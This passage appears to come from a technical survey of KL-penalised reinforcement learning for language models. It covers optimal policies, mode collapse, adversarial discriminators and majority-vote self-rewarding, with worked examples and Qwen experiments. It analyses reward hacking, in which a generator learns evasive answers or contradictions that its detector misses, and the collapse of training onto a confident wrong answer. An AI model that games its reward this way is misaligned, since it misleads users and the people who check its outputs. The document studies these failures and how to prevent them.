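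$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective and the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this identity to treat KL-penalised training as matching a target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

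How sharply the optimum separates two replies depends on $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two replies through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. The reply with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.1$ and 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.02$. At $\beta = 0.001$, a commonly used value, the factor exceeds $10^{43}$.

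### Four classes of answer

As an invented example, a hotel's chatbot has told a guest that breakfast ends at ten, and the guest asks about breakfast again. Its possible answers fall into four classes:

- **Specific and consistent:** "Until ten, and there's porridge." The reference model gives such answers half the time. Their reward is 0.90, slightly below the maximum because the detector is a little suspicious of any new detail.
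- **Caught contradiction:** "Breakfast ends at nine." Reference probability 0.30, reward 0.10.
- **Missed contradiction:** "Come down at half past ten and we'll do you some eggs." The conflict takes a step of inference, and the detector misses it. Reference probability 0.15, reward 0.95.
- **Evasive:** "Breakfast times can vary." Reference probability 0.05, reward 1.00.

The formula gives the following optimal shares.

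| | Specific, consistent | Caught | Missed | Evasive | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

A strong penalty gives roughly what the hotel wants. Caught contradictions nearly vanish and good answers become more common. But 0.65 is as high as the good answers ever get. Differentiating the formula shows why:

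$$\frac{d\log\pi^*(y)}{d(1/\beta)} = R(y) - \bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward at the optimum. As the penalty weakens, a class gains share only while its reward is above the average. The average reaches 0.90 at a $\beta$ of about 0.3, and from there every further rise in reward comes at the expense of the specific, consistent answers.

In this run, the reward rises from 0.67 to 0.99 and the detected contradictions disappear. The true contradiction rate, which includes undetected contradictions, also falls, from 45 to 19 per cent. Only a measure of whether guests learn when breakfast ends would reveal the problem.

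The same table describes how evasion grows during a run with no penalty. In an idealised version of policy-gradient training, each update multiplies a reply's probability by $\exp(\eta R)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales. After $n$ updates the generator is exactly the optimum for $\beta = 1/(n\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the share of good answers peaks after about 33 updates and falls to 5 per cent after 500. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a strong penalty, and choosing when to stop requires the same knowledge as choosing the penalty's strength.

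### What the KL penalty guarantees

A small KL divergence from the reference model limits how much quality the generator can lose, if quality is measured on a bounded scale. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between the two models by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This applies to true quality as well as to the reward. A generator with a KL divergence of 0.02 can therefore lose at most 0.1 in average quality. The guarantee quickly weakens as the divergence grows. The hotel chatbot's divergence is 0.42 at $\beta = 0.1$, which allows a loss of 0.46, and about 2.0 at $\beta = 0.02$, which allows a loss of the whole scale.

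Preference models usually have no maximum score, and with them an enormous reward can occur even at a tiny divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality plus an error and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. One reply in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those replies is 1,500. A generator that writes such replies one time in 200 gains about 7.5 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.07. If it instead writes replies with errors above a million one time in 200,000, it gains the same 7.5 with a divergence of only 0.00014. Almost all its text is unchanged, so its quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally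 that, under a heavy-tailed error, some generator achieves any desired reward at any positive divergence, however small, with essentially no gain in quality.

But they also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimum's true quality without bound. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies widely only for middling replies, whose quality is within one standard deviation of the mean. Selecting for ever higher scores then selects middling replies whose errors are large and positive.

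Heavy tails are probably not the main danger at present. The scores of two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. A consistency reward avoids the problem if it has a maximum, as an NLI confidence or a yes-or-no verdict does.

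Bounding the reward does not solve the problem in the hotel example. Rewards there never exceed 1, but the specific answers still vanish because the error depends on the kind of answer. Weak penalties have also failed in practice on tasks with bounded rewards. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used $\beta = 0.001$ to train a model on mathematics problems with an exploitable loophole. The model's true reward peaked at 0.505 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the data.

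### Why the optimum can favour few outputs

The formula only partly supports the KL penalty's reputation for preserving variety. If two replies earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio they had under the reference model at every $\beta$, so a good reply that was fifteen times rarer than the other stays fifteen times rarer. If the rewards differ slightly and $\beta$ is small, the reply with the higher reward gets nearly all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings the optimum itself concentrates on one kind of output. Collapse can therefore be the correct solution to the designers' objective, in which case better optimisation won't prevent it.

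A pass-or-fail reward removes one source of this trouble, because evasive answers no longer earn slightly more than specific ones and so don't come to dominate. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum for such a reward approaches the "filtered model", the reference model with the rejected outputs deleted and the rest rescaled. If the hotel's detector passed three classes and failed the caught contradictions, the shares would approach 0.71 specific, 0.21 missed and 0.07 evasive.

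However, when $\beta$ is exactly 0, every generator that writes only accepted replies earns the same reward, including one that always answers "Breakfast times can vary." Random false alarms also bring back the old ranking, because training responds to the average reward. If a judge fails specific answers at random one time in ten, their average reward is 0.90 again.

A real network may also be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate generator nearly reproduces the filtered model but produces invalid outputs 7 per cent of the time. Another produces them only 2 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single valid output. With those numbers, the second scores higher once $\beta$ is below about 0.06. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same pressure in the gradient, where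 the reward term is scaled by $1/\beta$ and increasingly dominates as $\beta$ shrinks.

Researchers disagree about how much the form of the penalty contributes to lost diversity. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the generator's own samples. Forward KL averages over the reference model's samples, so it heavily penalises a generator that stops writing something the reference model often writes. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the loss to reverse KL and recommends forward KL, which works like continual rehearsal of old material. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that the optimum under either version can be varied or concentrated, depending mainly on $\beta$ and the rewards.

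The hotel example supports the reply. With a forward penalty and $\beta = 0.02$, evasive answers have a share of 0.84 at the optimum, although the same $\beta$ may not make the penalty equally strong in both versions. The two positions are closer than they look, because GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the direction matters when a model can't fit its target, which Dymetman regards as the normal situation.

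*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the cause in the practice of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty merely opposes and only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the optimum gives outcomes probability in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead add a bonus for rarity to every reply whose reward is above a threshold $\tau$:

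$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) \quad\text{if } R(y)\ge\tau.$$

Here $z$ is a high-scoring reply that serves as an anchor, and all replies above the threshold end up equally likely. Treating each hotel class as one reply and setting $\tau = 0.85$ gives specific, missed and evasive answers a third of the probability each, at any of the values of $\beta$ in the table. That is far better than 5 per cent specific answers, but the other two-thirds still goes to missed and evasive answers, which are bad but which the discriminator accepts.

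### The game with a co-trained discriminator

Retraining the discriminator might correct its errors as the generator exploits them. The standard theory comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), usually shortened to GANs. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a text came from a human rather than the generator. Its training maximises the following quantity, and the generator's training minimises it:

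$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(y))].$$

Let $h$ be the distribution of human text and $\pi$ the generator's distribution. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D(y) = h(y)/(h(y)+\pi(y))$. If a remark about the weather makes up 10 per cent of human replies and 30 per cent of the generator's, this discriminator gives it a score of 0.25, which trains the generator to produce it less often. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator's distribution equals the human one and every text scores ½. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither model can do better by changing alone.

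*Enhancing Text Generation with Cooperative Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that even this ideal point is unstable, because any further update based on a discriminator that is right only half the time moves the generator away from it. If every text scored exactly ½, all advantages would be zero and the generator would not change. But the worry is reasonable, because a real discriminator's scores would vary slightly, say between 0.49 and 0.51, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would inflate those differences into full-sized updates.

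### A game that never settles

Reaching the equilibrium is a separate difficulty, and a game with two numbers shows it. Let $x$ be how much more often a chatbot mentions its cat than human speakers do, and $y$ the discriminator's penalty for mentioning it. The chatbot's training lowers $f(x,y) = xy$ and the discriminator's training raises it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at once, then

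$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two lines makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to show why plain gradient steps fail. The distance from equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, it is about 64 per cent larger after 100 steps, and the pair has circled the equilibrium roughly one and a half times.

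*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) explains this circling for a closely related game. The penalty keeps rising while the chatbot mentions its cat too often. It is therefore largest when the chatbot reaches the human rate, and it pushes the chatbot past that target. The chatbot then mentions the cat too rarely, so the penalty shrinks and turns into a bonus, which makes the chatbot mention the cat more often again.

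The spiral stops growing if the two models take turns, with the discriminator responding to the chatbot's updated behaviour. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that the distance from the equilibrium then stays bounded for small enough steps. The distance doesn't shrink to zero, so the chatbot keeps alternating between too much cat and too little. Its average behaviour over the whole run approaches the equilibrium, but developers would have to plan to deploy that average.

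### Damping and unequal learning rates

Mescheder and colleagues stop the cycling by penalising the discriminator for steep changes in its score, which acts like friction on a pendulum. In the two-number game, this means subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ from the discriminator's objective, so its update becomes $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \gamma y_t)$. For $\gamma$ below 2, the long-run factor per step on the squared distance falls from $1+\eta^2$ to $1 - \gamma\eta + \eta^2$, and the game converges whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $\eta$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks roughly a hundredfold in 100 steps. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs has a similar effect in their GAN.

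Other methods change the update rather than the objective. Gidel and colleagues study extrapolation, which updates each model using the gradient computed one step ahead. The factor becomes $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which reduces the distance by about 39 per cent over the same 100 steps. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) shows that the alternating version converges if a small fraction of the previous step is subtracted from the current one.

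A KL penalty can also damp the game, but it pulls towards the reference model rather than the equilibrium. Suppose the reference chatbot mentions its cat too often by 1 unit. Adding $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ to the chatbot's loss and subtracting $\tfrac12y^2$ from the discriminator's objective makes the game converge, but to $x = 0.5$, so half of the original fault is permanent. Song and colleagues found that training their persona chatbot on rewards alone was unstable, so they anchored it by interleaving ordinary training on human replies.

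Unequal learning rates are a popular remedy, but whether they work depends on the discriminator. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves convergence to a local equilibrium when the generator's learning rate becomes negligible beside the discriminator's. Among other conditions, the proof requires the discriminator to settle at a stable point for any fixed generator. This condition fails in the undamped game, where the penalty grows forever if the chatbot keeps mentioning its cat too often. With separate rates $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$, a suitably rescaled squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $1+\eta_x\eta_y$ per step, so slowing the generator slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it.

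With the damping term, the discriminator settles at $y = x/\gamma$. A slow generator then receives a penalty proportional to its excess and moves steadily to zero. Unequal rates therefore work well with damping but may not help without it.

### What clipping leaves unfixed

PPO's clipping keeps each update small but doesn't limit the total drift from the reference model, so *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats closeness to that model as a separate requirement. If each batch multiplies the probability of an evasive answer by 1.2, the hotel chatbot can go from 5 per cent evasive answers to 77 per cent in fifteen batches, even though every update stays within the clipping range.

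Clipping does not remove the rotation in a game. It can act like a smaller step size, but with $\eta = 0.01$ simultaneous updates still spiral outwards, and the spiral takes 10,000 steps instead of 100 to grow by about 65 per cent. Clipping also restrains only the generator, unless the discriminator has a similar limit.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) therefore adds several other stabilisers to PPO. In its game, the generator alters a correct step of a mathematical solution to introduce an error. Its reward is +1 if the discriminator accepts the error, 0 if the discriminator detects it, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. Both models have a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs, and both use optimistic gradients, which extrapolate by reusing the previous gradient and so need little extra computation. Half of the discriminator's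 examples are correct steps, and the rest come from present and past generators, so that it continues to detect old errors.

Juneja and colleagues offer a proof that the regularised game converges quickly to its equilibrium. The proof concerns probabilities over outputs rather than network weights, and they don't claim that their training finds the equilibrium. The proof also seems to need an extra condition. The penalties make each model's objective well behaved when the other model stays fixed, but when the two rewards aren't exact opposites, this doesn't guarantee that the joint process is stable. If each model gains by increasing some quantity whenever the other does, and that gain outweighs the penalties, the two can drive each other away from the equilibrium.

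### The label problem

All of this assumes that the discriminator can learn correctly from each new batch. A discriminator that separates human from machine text can, because the source of each text determines its label, but a contradiction detector gets no automatic labels. When the hotel chatbot writes a new sentence about eggs at half past ten, nothing in the sentence marks it as a contradiction.

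Human text can't replace the missing labels. A discriminator that treats all human replies as good and all generated ones as bad would penalise even a consistent reply for being generated. At the ideal equilibrium, the generator also reproduces human behaviour, including its faults, so if people playing a persona contradict it in 5 per cent of their replies, the generator does too.

The discriminator could label the new outputs itself. Wu and colleagues do this for a different task, judging whether two sentences are similar. Their discriminator labels generated pairs, keeps those it labels with enough confidence, and trains on them. The generator then trains on the pairs labelled similar. This cooperative arrangement avoids the opposed objectives that cause cycling in a GAN. But they prove that the generator approaches the class as the previous discriminator labels it, which is accurate only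 if that discriminator was accurate to begin with. In the hotel example, a detector that gives missed contradictions a score of 0.95 would label them consistent, and retraining on those labels would increase its confidence in the error.

New information has to come from another source. Juneja and colleagues compare each corrupted step with a reference solution, checking its numbers, terms and order of operations. That works for textbook mathematics but not for open conversation, where no reference exists. Cooper, the mathematics system described earlier, makes wrong solutions from correct ones. One could similarly insert contradictions into consistent dialogues, but these may be very different from the contradictions a generator learns to get past a detector. A stronger language model can also inspect the samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*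 (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find bad habits that a reward model encourages, but retraining the reward model on those habits did not end the reward hacking.

People can label a sample by hand, and training makes this more efficient. At $\beta = 0.1$, 28 per cent of the hotel chatbot's replies are missed contradictions, so a hundred labelled replies would contain about 28 of the examples the detector needs. Suppose retraining on them works perfectly and the reward for those replies drops from 0.95 to 0.10. The new optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would then be 79 per cent specific answers and 21 per cent evasive ones, a clear improvement.

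At $\beta = 0.02$, however, the same correction raises the share of evasive answers from 76 to 94 per cent. The annotators were asked about contradictions, and "Breakfast times can vary" doesn't contradict anything. Closing the gap of 0.10 between specific and evasive answers would help. If both scored 1.00, specific answers would remain ten times as likely as evasive ones at every $\beta$, as they are in the reference model. This requires labels for consistent replies that the detector scored too low. To make specific answers score higher than evasive ones, the annotators would need to label whether each reply told the guest anything.

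## Theory of rewarding agreement with oneself

A reward for agreement scores each answer by how many of the generator's other samples match it, so it needs no labels, whereas a contradiction detector needs fresh ones to stay accurate as the generator changes. But the most frequent answer is usually the one the generator was already most likely to give, so the reward makes that answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong.

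### Why the leading answer gains

Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the most known moons. The model answers Jupiter with probability 0.40, Saturn (the correct answer) with probability 0.35 and Uranus with probability 0.25. If the reward for a sample is the chance that another sample agrees with it, each answer's reward equals its probability. The average reward is $0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. Jupiter's reward is therefore 0.055 above average, Saturn's is 0.005 above and Uranus's is 0.095 below.

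The idealised update from the theory of fixed discriminators multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales. Here the rewards change after every update, because they are the probabilities themselves. With a step size of 1, the model changes as follows.

| Updates | Jupiter | Saturn | Uranus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
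| 10 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Saturn's probability holds steady at first, because Jupiter gains mostly at the expense of Uranus. But Jupiter's growth also raises the average reward, which exceeds Saturn's reward after one update, so Saturn's probability then falls. A majority vote concentrates probability faster, because the winning answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If Jupiter wins every vote, its probability is 0.64 after one update and 0.99 after five.

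### The collapse proposition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that when gradient ascent maximises a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, this is reward hacking. In the extreme case, a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem would always receive the full reward.

The argument is short. Suppose the leading answer, with probability $p$, wins every vote. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ then raises its log-probability by about

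$$\eta\,p\,\Big[(1-p)^2 + \sum_{j} p_j^2\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the other answers. For Jupiter at the start this is $0.218\,\eta$. The increase is positive whenever $p$ is below 1, so the probability can't settle anywhere else.

The proof simplifies by giving every answer its own adjustable parameter, whereas a real network shares parameters among answers and questions. It also treats the KL penalty as negligible. This second simplification matters little here, because with Jupiter winning every vote and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimum still gives Jupiter a probability of 0.9999.

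The assumption that the leader wins every vote is more doubtful. With three samples and random tie-breaking, Jupiter wins only 42 per cent of votes, Saturn 35 per cent and Uranus 23 per cent. If Saturn won enough early votes by chance, it could take the lead, and the reward would then favour Saturn. On average the updates still favour Jupiter, because the expected gradient, taken over all possible groups of three samples, points in the same direction as the gradient of the agreement reward. Small groups can therefore change which answer takes over, but one answer still tends to do so. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning without labels as converging towards a sharpened version of the initial distribution, with early success followed by collapse.

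### Three regimes

Developers try to prevent collapse with exploration, meaning any term in the reward or the loss that keeps the model's answers spread out. They usually choose its strength by trial and error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong it has to be.

They treat training on a single question as a flow, the limit of very many very small updates. The model has $n$ possible answers with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each determined by a logit $z_i$, so that $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. With the agreement reward and an exploration term that pulls the model towards the uniform distribution, the logits change at the rate

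$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S) + c\left(\frac1n - p_i\right), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The first term is the policy gradient of the agreement reward. It is the advantage $p_i - S$ multiplied by $p_i$, because the model samples answer $i$ with probability $p_i$. The second term, with strength $c$, lowers the logits of answers that have more than an equal share of the probability and raises those of answers that have less.

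The case of one leader with probability $M$, and $n-1$ rivals with equal probabilities $y$, shows how the two terms compete. The leader's advantage over a rival changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{M}{y} = (M-y)\left[\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M) - c\right].$$

The leader's probability $M$ rises if $c$ is less than $\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$ and falls if $c$ is greater. This threshold equals $1/n$ when the leader is barely ahead, rises to a maximum of $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ at $M = 1/2$, then falls to zero as $M$ approaches 1. For ten answers, the strength of exploration needed to stop a leader from taking over is as follows.

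| Leader's starting probability | Required $c$ |
|---|---|
| Just over 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.178 |
| 0.30 | 0.233 |
| 0.40 | 0.267 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.278 |

Hwang and Hwang prove that the two extreme values are boundaries for every starting point, including those with unequal rivals. When $c$ is below $1/n$, or 0.10 for ten answers, only collapsed states are stable, and from almost every starting point the initially most likely answer ends in the lead. When $c$ is above $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, or 0.278 for ten answers, every starting point leads to the uniform distribution. Between the boundaries, both outcomes are stable, and the starting point determines which one is reached. At $c = 0.2$, a leading answer that starts with probability 0.20 falls to 0.10, while one that starts at 0.30 grows to 0.76.

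A collapsed state in this model still leaves some probability on the other answers. At $c = 0.05$, for instance, the leading answer settles at a probability of 0.95. The alternative, a uniform distribution, is also undesirable because the model then picks among ten answers at random.

Preventing collapse also takes less exploration than undoing it. A strength of $c = 0.15$ keeps a nearly uniform model uniform, but a model that has already collapsed stays collapsed until $c$ exceeds 0.278. Exploration is therefore most effective early in training.

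For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, the boundaries are 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward, and 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority-vote reward. The agreement boundaries are slightly below the values above because the groups are finite. A strength tuned for the agreement reward can be far too weak for the majority-vote reward.

Some common remedies do not count as exploration in this analysis. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely answers more frequent, changes the speed of collapse but not its outcome. In one set of simulations, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100, as measured by the model's probabilities at temperature 1. A KL penalty helps only partly, because it pulls the model towards the reference model's preferences. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on unlabelled test questions with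 a majority-vote reward, uses a KL coefficient of 0.001. In a rough comparison, this is far below the required strength.

### Where a bonus for rare answers enters

A bonus for rare answers is more practical than pulling the model towards a uniform distribution, which makes little sense when the model can write any answer. If $N$ of the $G$ samples in a group give the same answer, each of those $N$ samples receives a bonus of $-c_b\log(N/G)$, where $c_b$ sets the strength.

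Adding this bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation has a very different effect from adding it afterwards. Suppose the model has nearly collapsed, and the answer is Jupiter in seven of eight samples and Saturn in the other. Each Jupiter sample gets 1 from the vote and a bonus of $0.134\,c_b$. The Saturn sample gets only a bonus, of $2.079\,c_b$. The Saturn sample has the higher total if $c_b$ exceeds $1/\log 7$, or 0.514.

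If the bonus is part of the reward, GRPO divides the whole sum, and this division cannot change which answer scored higher. The Saturn sample gets an advantage of +2.65 at $c_b = 0.6$ and −2.65 at $c_b = 0.5$, because the division removes the size of the difference in scores and keeps only its sign.

If the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the division enlarges the vote's penalty but not the bonus. The vote rewards, seven ones and a zero, have a standard deviation of 0.331, so the Saturn sample's deficit of 0.875 becomes −2.65. The bonus, measured from the group's average bonus, adds only $1.70\,c_b$. At $c_b = 0.6$ the total is −1.62, so training still makes the Saturn answer less likely. The bonus outweighs the vote only when $c_b$ exceeds 1.554, about three times the value needed when the bonus is added before the division.

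A model that still gives many different answers needs a somewhat smaller bonus than one that has collapsed. For groups of eight and free-form answers, Hwang and Hwang calculate a threshold of 1.375 after the division. A bonus between 1.375 and 1.554 can therefore keep a varied model from collapsing but can't restore variety to one that has already collapsed. Before the division, the threshold is 0.514 for both kinds of model.

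| Samples per group | Before division | After, varied model | After, collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| 16 | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| 32 | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| 64 | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

These thresholds come from exact sums for a single leader with equal rivals. The thresholds for a collapsed model show only whether the leader gains or loses probability, so they don't fully prove stability.

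### Why a minority answer cannot win

Neither kind of exploration can put Saturn ahead of Jupiter. Both rewards and both exploration terms treat all answers alike, so if two answers swapped probabilities, they would swap rewards too. Saturn would have to tie with Jupiter before overtaking it. But tied answers receive identical updates, so they stay tied, and running the flow backwards shows that they must always have been tied. Two answers that start with different probabilities therefore stay in the same order.

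Exploration can keep Saturn among the samples, where a verifier with astronomical data could select it. Saturn can become the leading answer only if a signal distinguishes it from Jupiter by something other than frequency. The result describes the average flow for one question, so sampling noise or parameters shared with other questions can still change the order of the answers.

### Tests on Qwen models

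Hwang and Hwang tested the predictions on small Qwen language models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, by writing a single letter, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. They started from a collapsed model and slowly increased the pull towards uniformity under the agreement reward. In all four runs the model left its collapsed state at the predicted 0.243 or within one measurement of it.

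They then used the majority-vote reward with the bonus, for groups of 8 to 64 samples. Every run at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed, and no run at about 1.2 times did. The questions shared parameters and mostly collapsed onto the same letter, and some later switched letters together. The theory can't fully explain this because it models the flow for a single question.

The most realistic test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most frequent answer was initially wrong on half of them. Training ran for 200 steps with groups of eight. A problem counted as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95 per cent of the samples that contained an answer. The measure excluded problems that started near collapse.

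Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of problems collapsed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to between 0 and 2 per cent in all six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division made almost no difference, and 62 to 77 per cent of problems still collapsed in five runs. In further runs, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, consistent with the predicted values of 0.514 and 1.375.

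Preventing collapse had a drawback. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples is correct.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
| Majority vote, no bonus | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Majority vote, bonus of 0.6 before division | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

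Collapse can raise pass@1, as a hypothetical set of ten questions shows. Suppose the correct answer is the model's most likely answer on six questions, with probability 0.5, and has probability 0.2 on the other four, where one wrong answer is more likely. A single sample is right 38 per cent of the time, and 32 samples almost always include the correct answer. After the model collapses completely onto its most likely answers, a single sample is right 60 per cent of the time, but no number of samples will solve the other four questions.

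Training looks worst in the last column, where a separate model that scores the steps of a solution chose among 32 samples and the untrained model did better than either trained one. The bonus recovered part of what majority-vote training had lost, but a developer with a good scoring model would have done better not to train on these votes. This subset may be unusually unfavourable to the method, since majority-vote training didn't raise the accuracy of the majority answer there. Hwang and Hwang also tested only one model family in free-form training and didn't test any competing remedies for collapse.

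### Guarantees for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic theory. In each round of training, the current model $\pi_t$ writes $n$ pairs of responses, and the reward for a response is the log-probability that $\pi_t$ assigns to it. The next model maximises this reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$.

With penalty strength $\beta$, the formula for the optimum gives

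$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Jupiter's probability goes from 0.40 to 0.46 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.99 after five. The KL penalty only slows the process, because it penalizes distance from the latest model rather than the original.

Fu and colleagues prove that this concentration also happens when the model learns from a finite number of samples. They assume that the class of models under consideration contains the optimum of each round, and that $\beta$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The model's most likely response must also have at least some probability $m > 0$ for every prompt in every round, and its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least a margin $\gamma > 0$. Let $\kappa_0$ be the average over prompts of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top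 response. A model that gives its top response a probability of 0.4 on every prompt has $\kappa_0 = 2.5$. After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nm})^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

Here $y_T^*$ is the final model's most likely response to prompt $x$, and $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives that response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, so with enough samples the model puts nearly all its probability on one response for most prompts.

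The bound does not depend on whether the response is correct. A model that assigns probability 0.99 to Jupiter satisfies it as well as one that assigns probability 0.99 to Saturn. The guarantee and the collapse proposition therefore imply the same outcome of training. Fu and colleagues regard a diffuse model as the problem and concentration as the solution, whereas Hwang and Hwang regard concentration as the failure. Which view is more useful depends on how often the most probable response is correct.

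Concentration does help the many systems that use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. If a complete response has more than half the probability, each of its tokens also has more than half at its step, so greedy decoding finds the response. Below one half, greedy decoding can start with a more likely token and miss the best response. Fu and colleagues also show that one round of training may not be enough. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the top response stays at or below one half is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class.

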